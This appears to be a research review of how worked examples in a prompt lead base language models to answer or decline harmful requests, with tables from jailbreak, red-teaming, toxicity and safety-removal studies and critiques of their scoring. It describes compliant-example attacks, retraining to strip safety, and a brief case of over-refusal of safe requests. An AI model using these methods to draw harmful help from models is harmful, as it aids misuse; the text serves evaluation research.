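A few-shot prompt keeps the request as a question and puts answered questions before it, whereas a completion-framed prompt supplies the first words of the answer. Base models that ignore a bare question often answer it properly after two or three such examples, and Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that this holds for harmful questions too. Other kinds of examples make the same models decline.

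### A page of cookery questions

Suppose someone types "How do I stop rice sticking to the pan?" into a base model and gets three more questions about rice. They try again with two answered questions at the top of the prompt. The first asks how long to boil an egg, with the answer "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one, then straight into cold water." The second asks whether bread freezes well, with the answer "Yes, for about three months, but slice it first." The prompt now looks like a cookery column in which every question gets a short, complete answer, so the most likely text after the rice question is another such answer, perhaps "Rinse the rice, keep the heat low and leave the lid on."

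Neither example mentions rice, so whatever the model writes about rice comes from its pretraining. The examples only show the model what kind of page it is continuing.

Xie, Liang and Raghunathan (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace the ability to learn from examples in a prompt to the coherence of ordinary documents. A web page tends to keep one subject and style throughout, so a model that predicts it well has to infer early what sort of page it is. A prompt full of examples requires the same skill. To test this idea, they trained two quite different types of network on a small artificial dataset with hidden themes of this kind, and both learned from examples in the prompt. The order of the examples affected the results, and in some cases a prompt with no examples worked better than one with a few.

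The formula behind this reading, as given in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), is Bayes' rule. Write θ for the hidden task and (x₁, y₁) … (xₖ, yₖ) for the examples. Then

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, θ)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after a bare question the model assigns a 10% probability to the text being a page of full answers, and that a question with a full answer is 20 times as likely on such a page as elsewhere. One example raises that probability to 69%, two raise it to 98%, and three raise it to 99.9%, so a fourth would change it very little.

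The derivation proves only that someone who reasoned by Bayes' rule would update in this way. We are assuming that a language model does something equivalent, but the assumption is useful because it leads to a prediction about harmful requests. Suppose one cookery columnist answers every letter, and another answers all except those asking how to poison a guest. Both would give the same advice about eggs. Harmless examples should therefore make the model more likely to answer, but they shouldn't change the odds it assigned to the two columnists in pretraining. An example that answers or declines a harmful question should change those odds.

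### Answers without questions

If the examples mainly indicate what kind of document the model is continuing, the questions in them may hardly matter. An and colleagues, who also trained models on responses without instructions, tested this by removing the questions from a prompt. They used a version of URIAL, a fixed prompt that makes a base model behave like a polite assistant, with four question-and-answer pairs, one of them a refusal of an unsafe request. They ran the prompt with and without the questions on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 800 ordinary and 200 unsafe requests. GPT-4 rated the responses to both prompts about the same on every quality it scored, including safety. The models therefore answered ordinary requests and handled unsafe ones appropriately even when the prompt didn't show which kind of question to refuse.

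In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) varied the examples more systematically. They scored the models on the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of harmless tasks, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 to 10.

| Contents of the three examples | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
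| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone did nearly as well as complete pairs. Questions alone made results worse, as one would expect if a base model tends to continue a list of unanswered questions with another question. Mismatched answers hurt results most. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels in the examples barely hurt performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks, but a wrong label in those tasks still shows the set of possible labels. A paragraph about chess after a question about soup is instead good evidence that the answers on the page are unrelated to the questions.

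The scores in the "no examples" row are surprisingly high. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, as URIAL did, and the two base models scored within 0.7 points of their URIAL scores without examples. The bare Mistral model's score changed a great deal at other settings, with temperature having the most influence. Some of the off-task output that people attribute to base models therefore comes from the decoding settings. For example, a repetition penalty directly discourages a model from repeating the question.

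Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, measured what a base model can do without examples or further training. They checked how often a model assigned a higher probability to a good response to an instruction than to a good response to a different instruction. The base version of Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. It could already match answers to questions, but it rarely wrote the answers because it assigned an even higher probability to other text, such as a further question.

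Small adjustments can make a base model follow instructions better. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied a base model's token probabilities by factors from three hand-written rules, which gradually raised the chance of stopping, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned one, while the plain base model won 2.4%. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. A Llama 2 model trained only to write recipes from their titles won 14.6% on general instructions, though one trained on chess games won only 2.1%. OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, gave similar results, so hidden instruction data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

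In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), who designed URIAL, examined which tokens later training changes. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests and checked where the base model ranked each token of the answers. The base model ranked the chat model's token first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%. The differences clustered near the start of the answers and in stock words, including those that open a refusal.

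These percentages overstate how close the base model is to a chat model. At each position the base model received everything the chat model had written so far, much as a completion test supplies an opening. It could therefore agree on the fortieth word of a sensible answer even if it would not have written the first. Worked examples leave the model to write its own first word, but make a sensible one more likely.

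### The 2024 test on harmful requests

Wang and colleagues tested five base models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on their 240 harmful questions from eight prohibited categories. They asked each question in four formats. The first had only the labels "Query:" and "Answer:", and the second added three basic worked examples with answers by an older OpenAI model. The third used URIAL, and the fourth used three examples the team wrote for the purpose, in which the assistant complies. For comparison, the team retrained the chat version of each model on a small set of harmful data, a method called Shadow Alignment, and gave it the question alone.

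GPT-4 rated every output from 1 to 5 on relevance (how far it does what the malicious user asked), clarity (how concise and well ordered it is), factuality (how accurate it is), depth (the evidence it offers in support) and detail (its technical content). GPT-4 had instructions not to mark an answer down for being illegal or unethical. The risk score is the average of the five ratings.

| Base model | Question alone | Basic examples | URIAL | Retrained chat version | Purpose-written examples |
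|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.93 | 4.30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 3.54 | 3.29 | 3.75 | 4.15 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 3.71 | 3.29 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.80 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 2.96 | 3.99 |

The purpose-written examples raised the score by 1.07 to 1.56 points over the question alone, and the resulting score was higher than the retrained chat model's in every row. The team describe their scores as above 4, but only the three Llama models scored that high. Llama 2 7B averaged above 3.9 in each of the eight categories. The 7B and 13B models also scored above 3 in Chinese, German and French, though they scored higher in English.

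Scores levelled off at about three examples for both models, much as in the invented cookery numbers. When the total number of examples was fixed, scores also rose with the number of harmful ones, as expected from the example of the two columnists.

With worked examples, Llama 2 7B's relevance score rose only from 3.93 to 4.44, while depth rose from 2.01 to 3.93 and clarity from 3.38 to 4.90. The model had mostly been addressing the harmful questions without the examples. If the 3.93 is an average of ratings from 1 to 5, at most 27% of those ratings can have been a 1, the rating for outputs that refuse or go off topic. The labels "Query:" and "Answer:" had already done much to keep the model on task, and the examples mainly improved the answers it wrote.

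The basic examples scored higher than the purpose-written ones on relevance for all five models (4.72 against 4.22 for Llama 2 70B), but lower on every other aspect. Getting a model to address the request was easier than getting it to do well on the other aspects.

### How a refusal raises the risk score

Averaging the five aspects gives a misleading risk score when a model refuses. With URIAL in front of the question, Llama 2 70B scored 1.22 on relevance. If the judge gave whole numbers, at least 78% of its ratings were a 1. But the same outputs scored 4.99 on clarity, 4.99 on factuality and 3.77 on depth, because a well-written refusal is clear and accurate and gives reasons. The average across all five aspects was 3.29. With the question alone, the model scored 3.55 on relevance and averaged 3.13. The published risk score is therefore slightly higher when the model nearly always fails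 to help the malicious user than when it usually tries to.

A refusal rated 5 for clarity and factuality and 1 for everything else would average 2.6, more than Baichuan2 got for its attempts to answer the bare questions. The flaw affects four of the five ratings, because only relevance depends on whether the output helps.

Multiplying by relevance instead of averaging it in fixes most of this problem. If R̄ is the relevance rating and Q̄ is the mean of the other four ratings, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the product R̄ × Q̄ is zero for any output that gives no help, just as the StrongREJECT score is zero for refusals. The last column of the table shows this product for Llama 2 70B, calculated from the published averages. The values are approximate because the product of two averages differs from the average of the products, which would require the ratings of each output.

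| Llama 2 70B | Relevance | Published average | R̄ × Q̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 1.22 | 3.29 | 0.04 |
| Question alone | 3.55 | 3.13 | 0.32 |
| Retrained chat version | 3.14 | 3.70 | 0.38 |
| Basic examples | 4.72 | 3.71 | 0.57 |
| Purpose-written examples | 4.22 | 4.20 | 0.64 |

The main finding holds, since the purpose-written examples still score highest, and they now score twice as high as the question alone. URIAL now scores lowest. The basic examples, which had tied with the retrained chat model, now score well above it, so the published average hid how much effect even crude examples had.

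Refusals also raised the retrained chat model's published average, because they scored well on clarity. Its relevance score of 3.14 suggests that it still declined or missed a fair number of requests. The match with malicious retraining was therefore probably less close than Wang and colleagues present it.

### Examples that make a model decline

Lin and colleagues designed URIAL to test whether a base model could serve as an assistant with no further training, not to elicit harm. Their prompt has three worked examples and a system prompt that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. One example answers a morally dubious request with sympathy, an explanation of the ethical problem and better suggestions. The whole prompt is about 1,000 tokens long.

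ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful or provocative requests from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with a plain template and 4.29 with URIAL. Llama 2 70B rose from 1.50 to 4.96, nearly matching its chat version's 5.00. In the misuse study, the same prompt gave relevance ratings of 2.52, 1.32 and 1.22 for the 7B, 13B and 70B models. By both sets of ratings, the larger models followed the cautious examples more closely. With compliant examples instead, relevance hardly differed between sizes (4.44, 4.25 and 4.22).

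The 70B model's relevance rating of 1 probably reflects refusals of the harmful requests, although the rubric gives off-topic text the same score. In URIAL's tests on 800 ordinary requests, the model scored 4.72 out of 5 for helpfulness with the same prompt, above its chat version's 4.50, so it could answer questions in that format. The misuse study has no harmless control of its own.

The largest model, Llama 2 70B, scored well on safety even without the example containing the dubious request. Lin and colleagues also ran it with the system prompt and a single example, about renewable energy, and its safety score was 4.88. Presumably this was largely due to the system prompt, which mentions harmlessness and declining controversial topics. Examples with neither a system prompt nor a careful answer raised safety far less. Three plain instruction-and-answer pairs lifted Llama 2 7B's safety score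 from 1.57 to only 1.97, and a version with ten or so pairs chosen to resemble each request reached 2.17. Its helpfulness rose more over the same steps, from 3.05 to 3.32 and then 3.98, so ordinary examples taught the model to answer without making it much more careful.

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of the URIAL prompt on the three Llama 2 base models. They used 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the safety of the outputs from 1 to 5.

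| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Labels for question and answer | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Labels and system prompt | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Examples only | 4.17 | 4.70 | 4.99 |
| Labels, system prompt and examples | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

In the first two rows, adding the labels made all three models look less safe, by 0.42 to 0.65 points. It also made them more useful on ordinary requests, where the 7B model's helpfulness rose from 1.61 to 2.68. The models looked safer with the bare question because they were failing to answer anything. Mistaking that failure for safety is a common error in measuring base models.

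Judges don't always give almost empty outputs a high safety score. When Huang and colleagues gave the 70B model the system prompt without labels or examples, its outputs averaged about eight words, and its safety score was 1.55, lower than for the bare question. Two judges that rate safety on a scale, or one judge given two different prompts, can score such outputs differently.

The examples alone brought the 70B model's score to 4.99, so a system prompt isn't necessary either. Adding the system prompt to the examples made the smaller models less helpful, but not the 70B model. The 7B model's helpfulness fell from 4.36 to 4.25, while its safety rose from 4.17 to 5.00.

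As with SafeBeam, anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the careful prompt. The URIAL results fit the effect of Vicuna's system prompt on Pythia. This matters for measuring compliance, because a prompt that keeps a base model on task as a helpful assistant also pushes it towards refusal.

### Knowledge or style?

Wang and colleagues conclude that base models can produce high-quality harmful content with little effort by the user. That conclusion depends on whether the examples draw out what the model knows or only teach it to sound knowledgeable.

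The argument that a base model knows the answers without the examples is that three worked examples in a prompt don't contain facts about 240 other questions, so any correct detail must come from the weights. Evidence that base models already rank good answers above mismatched ones supports this, at least for harmless questions.

The argument for style starts from one of the study's comparisons. When the team gave Llama 2 7B examples with poorer answers, relevance barely changed (4.42 against 4.44), but factuality fell from 4.70 to 4.14 and depth from 3.93 to 2.75. Poorer examples can't have removed facts from the model, but it may have recalled fewer of them when it wrote less, which would be a real loss of help. Or GPT-4, which rated the answers, may have trusted a well-presented answer more than a rough one with the same content. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, and Wang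 and colleagues don't report a check by subject experts. In the human check they do report, people approved GPT-4's explanations of its ratings 87.5% of the time, after the team had revised the rubric several times.

A harmless control would have helped here too. Lin and colleagues' results are a rough substitute, because they tested the same base model on ordinary requests and scored it on a similar scale. In their tests, URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's depth from 2.69 to 3.88 and its factuality from 3.14 to 4.16. In the misuse study, examples raised depth from 2.01 to 3.93 and factuality from 3.75 to 4.70. The gains are broadly similar, which suggests that the examples mostly made the model better at answering questions in general, including harmful ones. The comparison is loose because the requests, rubrics and examples all differ.

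The decoding settings may also have widened the gap. The misuse study lists a temperature of 0.8 and no repetition penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that a base model is much more sensitive to temperature without examples in its prompt than with them. A zero-shot baseline with greedy decoding and a repetition penalty might have scored well above 3.05, which would have made the improvement from adding examples smaller. An attacker can change those settings too, so a smaller improvement wouldn't mean the models are any safer.

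### Newer base models

All the models in the misuse study date from 2023, and Wang and colleagues ask whether their findings extend to newer and larger models. Recent work only partly answers this, because the completion tests in *Safety Pretraining* and by Sam and colleagues used newer base models but no worked examples. Some newer models also refuse nearly all direct requests to begin with, as the Qwen model in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* did.

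On ordinary tasks, newer base models given worked examples still score below their chat versions. With URIAL, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 8.27 for the instruct version. Zhao and colleagues, who had access to the unreleased base version of GPT-4, found that it scored 7.96 with URIAL, compared with 8.96 for the finished GPT-4. The gap was wider on the second turn, where the user asks a follow-up question. The scores there were 5.04 and 9.03, probably because the prompt contained no examples of a follow-up. Adding more good examples from an instruction dataset helped, but the gains leveled off after 10 to 30 examples.

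*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports the most relevant recent test, which uses a cue much shorter than a worked example. The researchers added a few tokens to the start of answers from the base version of Olmo 3 7B, whose midtraining data included instruction data and reasoning traces. They then ran XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. With one opening, the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of the unsafe prompts. With another that differed only in punctuation and spacing, the rate was 0.2%. A third opening, an apology, made the model refuse safe requests as well, including one about stopping a Python process.

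The inference reading doesn't easily explain the gap between the first two openings. Both brought the model closer to reasoning traces, so similarity to those traces can't by itself account for the difference in harmful responses. For a newer base model, the compliance rate under any single set of examples may therefore depend on formatting details that nobody deliberately chose. A tester who wants to compare examples would have to hold the punctuation fixed, or vary it deliberately and report the spread of results.

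## Do larger base models produce more harm?

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 base models with worked examples and found that the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter models addressed harmful questions about equally well. Other studies compare a much wider range of sizes but use different measures of harm. Some score how rude a model's text is, some ask people to rate how well they succeeded in making the model misbehave, and some estimate how much dangerous knowledge it would pass on. Rudeness and the success ratings change little or inconsistently with size, while dangerous knowledge rises steadily.

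### Ratings by human attackers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and get it to behave badly. They collected 38,961 attacks, most of them conversations of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two outputs and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

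The assistants ran on Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The simplest version, which the researchers call the plain language model, was a base model with no safety measure, prompted with one sample conversation. The results don't show how it would have responded to a request alone, but the sample conversation probably prevented much of the off-task output that a request alone produces.

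By the workers' own ratings, the plain model was about as easy to attack at 52 billion parameters as at 2.7 billion. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, since workers attacked the smallest plain model 1,151 times and the largest 1,414 times. Ratings between 0 and 4 have a standard deviation of at most 2, so if the attacks were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a 95% margin of error of at most 0.16 points. The real margin is wider because about 50 workers made roughly 80% of all the attacks, but a large effect of model size should still have been visible.

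The researchers trained another version to behave as if it had been given a prompt of 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It wasn't significantly harder to attack than the plain model. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same prompt had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests, especially at 52 billion parameters. They suggest that the fixed sentence openings used in those tests are less adversarial than a person in conversation. The same difference may explain why the URIAL prompt looked so effective on fixed lists of requests.

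The worker sees eight outputs per conversation, two in each of four turns. If each output independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, 57% of conversations would contain at least one harmful output. If a prompt cut that chance to 5%, the figure would still be 34%.

Only the models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, and only on one measure. That measure was a harmlessness score from a separate network, which the researchers had trained on workers' choices between pairs of outputs. The lowest score in a conversation was higher for larger models. But the researchers had trained these models to raise that same network's scores, so part of the trend may come from larger models being better at earning high scores. The workers' ratings of the same models showed no clear trend with size.

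The ratings are also noisy. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. Random disagreement like this averages out over thousands of attacks. A more serious problem is that the workers may not have known whether an answer was right. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether the workers had the expertise to judge replies about weapons or drugs, and found that some of the home addresses the assistants gave out appeared to be invented. A worker could rate a small model's fabrication as highly as a large model's correct answer, so the ratings could stay flat as models get larger even if the larger models give much more useful help.

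### Toxicity in the Gopher models

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) measured continuation toxicity in six DeepMind base models, ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion (Gopher). All six trained on 300 billion tokens of the same collection, MassiveText, so differences between them come from size and the computing power that goes with it. The paper used a tenth of the RealToxicityPrompts openings and the usual 25 continuations. The table gives the toxicity probability with no opening and after toxic and non-toxic openings.

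| Model | No opening | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 117M | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 417M | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1.4B | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 7.1B | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Gopher, 280B | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 1.4B, trained on C4 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

With no opening, the larger models were somewhat less toxic. After an opening, the probability rose with model size up to about 1.4 billion parameters and then dropped, so there was no clear trend.

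Size does have an effect when the same outputs are summarized differently. Rae and colleagues also grouped the openings by toxicity and averaged the scores of the continuations, instead of taking the worst of 25. Every model wrote more toxic text after more toxic openings, and the increase was steeper for larger models, though the effect of size levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. The worst-of-25 figures probably don't show this because even the smallest model produced something toxic after 85% of the toxic openings, which left little room for larger models to do worse.

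Better prediction should produce a steeper slope. On the web, an abusive half-sentence usually has an abusive ending, and a model that predicts web text better will reproduce that pattern. The smallest models fail to reproduce it, which can look like good behaviour. In one printed example, the opening insults a politician, and the 44-million-parameter model continues with a garbled, almost unrelated news story. Perspective scored the opening 0.86 and the continuation 0.10. Treating that low score as good behaviour is the same error as counting an off-task output as safe.

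Larger models follow polite context more closely too. Rae and colleagues gave Gopher a prompt describing a respectful and inclusive assistant, and rewrote the openings as questions from a user. Toxicity then no longer rose with size. From 117 million parameters upwards it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions. The larger Llama 2 models likewise followed URIAL's cautious examples more closely than the smaller ones. Whether a larger base model appears ruder or politer on average therefore depends on how many rude and polite contexts the test contains.

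Rae and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data probably affects toxicity more than size does. Their evidence is in the last two rows of the table, where GPT-2 was the most toxic model in every column and a model trained on C4, a public collection of web pages, was among the least toxic. But GPT-2 came from another developer and differs in more than its data. A better comparison is between the two models with 1.4 billion parameters, one trained on C4 and one on MassiveText. With no opening, they scored 0.12 and 0.19, a gap of 7 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six MassiveText models, whose sizes differ by a factor of more than 6,000, is also 7 points. After non-toxic openings, the two gaps are 7 and 8 points. Changing the data once had about as much effect as the whole range of sizes, which supports the weaker claim that data can matter about as much as size.

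The models also generated text that was less toxic than their training data. Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 0.8% of the training text, but to only 0.4% of Gopher's unprompted text. Without a prompt, increasing model size did not amplify the toxicity of the training data.

### The Pythia family

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a later test of the same kind with 425,000 openings in 17 languages. They took the openings from whole web documents instead of single sentences, so the openings average about 400 tokens. They gave a sample of them to 62 models, generated ten continuations of each opening, and compared the models' average Perspective scores.

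Earlier papers disagreed about whether larger models are more toxic. According to Jain and colleagues, the developers of LLaMA and Llama 2 found that toxicity rose with size, while Gehman and colleagues and the developers of Chinchilla found that it didn't always. Across all the base models in the new test, the correlation between size and toxicity was 0.015. This was statistically significant because the test had so many continuations, but size accounted for only about 0.02% of the variation in scores.

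Jain and colleagues suspected that size matters only within a family, where the training data stays the same, and tested this on Pythia, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Toxicity rose with size and levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters, with a difference of at most 0.1 standard deviations between 2.8 and 12 billion. The models above 1 billion parameters scored at least 0.3 standard deviations higher than the smallest. If scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.3 would mean that a random continuation from the larger model was more toxic than one from the smallest about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

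This fits the Gopher results fairly well, since toxicity in both families rises among small models and plateaus at a few billion parameters. It also helps explain why the earlier papers conflict, because comparisons across families mix the effect of size with that of the data. But the claim in the paper's abstract that toxicity increases with model size is too broad. Most base models that people would worry about have more than 2.8 billion parameters, and the Pythia results give little reason to expect a model with 70 billion parameters to be more toxic than one with 7 billion.

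Memorisation may also explain part of the rise among the small Pythia models. Many of the English openings come from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, including a part of it scored for rude words. The models had therefore probably trained on the originals of many of the texts they were continuing. Larger models memorise more of their training text, as the researchers point out when they compare toxicity to memorisation, so some of the difference between the 70-million-parameter model and the rest could come from recall of particular rude documents. Running the same comparison on openings written after the Pile was collected would test this.

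### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons mostly concern chat models, and their results conflict. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the share of unsafe outputs from Google's Gemma 3 models, apparently the chat versions, was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The researchers read the outputs and found that the larger model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full, whereas the smallest refused.

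*Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for programming tasks, where larger models gave fewer harmful responses. It suggests this is because organisations able to train very large models can also spend more on safety training. That would explain the trend across developers, but it wouldn't apply to base models.

Across model families, newer training data can matter more than size. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, gave the most toxic responses of the models tested, and Qwen3 4B, which is about five times as large, gave the least toxic. The paper calls these responses "base-model" outputs, but that may only mean the researchers had not yet applied their detoxification method.

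*Safety Mid-Training* compares base models on harmful requests more directly, though on a small scale. Before any extra training, the largest of the three Qwen3 base models had the lowest attack success rate, but the larger of the two Llama 3.2 models had a higher rate than the smaller one. Neither family covers a wide range of sizes. The largest Qwen3 model also scored more than twice as high as the smallest on ordinary tasks, so when it did comply, its answers were probably much better than the smallest model's.

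### Knowledge multiplied by compliance

The research organisation FAR.AI has built a measure that takes this into account. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. Measuring this directly would take a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. They estimate it instead with a product,

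E = a × c

where c is the share of dangerous open-ended requests with which the model complies, as labelled by the StrongREJECT judge. The other factor, a, is the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The WMDP questions are harmless in themselves, but knowledge of the answers tends to go with knowledge that could do harm. The toolkit takes whichever of the letters A to D the model considers most probable as its answer, so even a model inclined to refuse gives one.

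If a and c apply to the same requests and are independent, E is the expected share of requests that get a correct, compliant answer. Suppose two models each comply with 60 of 100 dangerous requests, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 80%. A judge that checks only for compliance gives both an ASR of 60%, but the weaker model gives 30 correct answers and the stronger one 48. The difference is larger for tasks with several steps. If a task needs five correct answers in a row and errors are independent, the weaker model completes it 3% of the time when it complies, and the stronger one 33%. Risk can therefore rise even if the compliance rate stays constant.

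Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to chat models from the Llama 3 family, before and after removing their safety training. The table gives the biology results. The first three columns of figures are for the models after a short retraining on harmful examples, and the last gives the product for the original chat model.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product | Product before removal |
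|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The product of accuracy and compliance doubled between the smallest and the largest model. Accuracy rose by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by 1.4, so knowledge accounts for slightly more than half of the growth. Most of the rise in compliance came below 8 billion parameters. The team also used a second removal method that alters the weights directly, without training. With this method, the 8B and 70B models complied with 98% and 99% of the biology requests, so the growth in the product, from 0.73 to 0.81, came almost entirely from knowledge.

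Testing only the released versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chat models would wrongly suggest that larger models are safer. With safety training intact, the product fell from 0.50 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.18 at 72 billion, because the larger models refused more. After the harmful retraining, it rose from 0.53 to 0.77 over the same range.

### How far to trust the product

The assumption that knowledge and compliance are independent could be wrong, for example if a model complies mainly where it knows least. If the accuracy rate a and the compliance rate c applied to the same questions, the share answered both correctly and compliantly would have to lie between a + c − 1 and the smaller of a and c. That range is 0.15 to 0.57 for the retrained 1B model and 0.65 to 0.80 for the 405B model. The ranges don't overlap, so the largest model would have a higher share than the smallest however knowledge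 and compliance are related. The ranges for neighbouring sizes do overlap, so they can't show which of two neighbouring models has the higher share.

Guessing inflates the scores of weak models. A model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right, so if it always complied, its product would be 0.25. Replacing accuracy a with (a − 0.25) / 0.75, so that guessing counts as zero, gives a product of 0.25 for the 1B model and 0.64 for the 405B model. The product then grows by a factor of 2.6 instead of 2.1.

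The measure also doesn't capture how well a model writes. Dombrowski and colleagues checked this separately, using 100 harmless trivia questions as a control. The harmful retraining cut the 1B model's quality score from 0.80 to 0.58, but the 405B model's only from 0.97 to 0.92. The product therefore doesn't fully reflect how much general usefulness small models lost, which again suggests that it understates the effect of size.

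The researchers warn that the product could also overstate what models can do, if they are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP. Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than writing instructions that work, and nobody checked the open-ended answers for accuracy. The figures are best read as a ranking of models from the same family, not as the share of attempts that would succeed.

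### What carries over to base models

Dombrowski and colleagues caution in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, that the toolkit is built for chat models and may need changes before it can test base models. The two factors in the product apply to base models to different degrees.

Base models should have almost all the knowledge that their safety-trained versions have. Removing safety training hardly changed the Llama models' accuracy, which stayed at 0.85 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The team concludes that safety training mostly suppresses compliance and leaves knowledge in place. Most of that knowledge must have come from pretraining, because later training uses far less text. It would be fairly easy to measure in base models, because comparing the probabilities of four letters doesn't require the model to write an answer. A small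 base model may still need a few harmless worked examples to show it that a letter should come next.

Compliance results from chat models with their safety training removed don't carry over to base models. Those chat models still answer whatever the user asks, but a base model's compliance depends on the prompt. When the prompt contains only the request, larger base models may comply more because they stay on task more, or newer ones may comply less because their pretraining data contains more refusals. Adding compliant examples to the prompt removes much of this variation, and relevance then hardly differed between the three Llama 2 sizes. If knowledge rose with size in that family as it did in Llama 3, the 70B model would have been the most useful to a malicious user despite its similar relevance score.

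A size comparison for base models would therefore, at every size, use the same set of examples, measure compliance and hazardous knowledge separately, and include a harmless control. It would also need several sizes, including large ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that extrapolating from small models is less reliable when a trend reverses with size, or falls and then rises. Gopher's toxicity after non-toxic openings, for example, rose up to 1.4 billion parameters and was lower at 7.1 billion. The completion tests of safety pretraining all used models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is close to that peak. In the Llama 3 family, a model of about that size had much less hazardous knowledge than the largest.

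## How much effort does harmful help from base weights take?

Researchers usually measure attack success rate with one prompt format and one attempt per request. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also rewrite the prompt, sample again or train the model further. Attacker effort is the total effort these steps take, and it can be measured separately for each step.

| Part of the effort | A possible measure |
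|---|---|
| Skill | Whether a novice, a programmer or a subject specialist can do it |
| Working time | Hours spent writing prompts, collecting data and reading outputs |
| Prompt length | Tokens, or number of worked examples |
| Attempts | Outputs sampled per request |
| Training data | Number of examples or tokens, and the price of getting them |
| Computing | Hours on a graphics processor (GPU), or dollars |
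| Checking | Share of correct outputs that the person can recognise |

Skill, working time and checking are the hardest kinds of effort to measure, because that takes human participants. The studies below mostly report prompts, attempts, data and computing.

Getting harmful help from a model also takes more effort for the first person than for later users, who can copy a working prompt or retrained weights that someone else has uploaded. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that many open models already have "uncensored" versions online. Users of these versions only have to download them.

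### One rate or a curve

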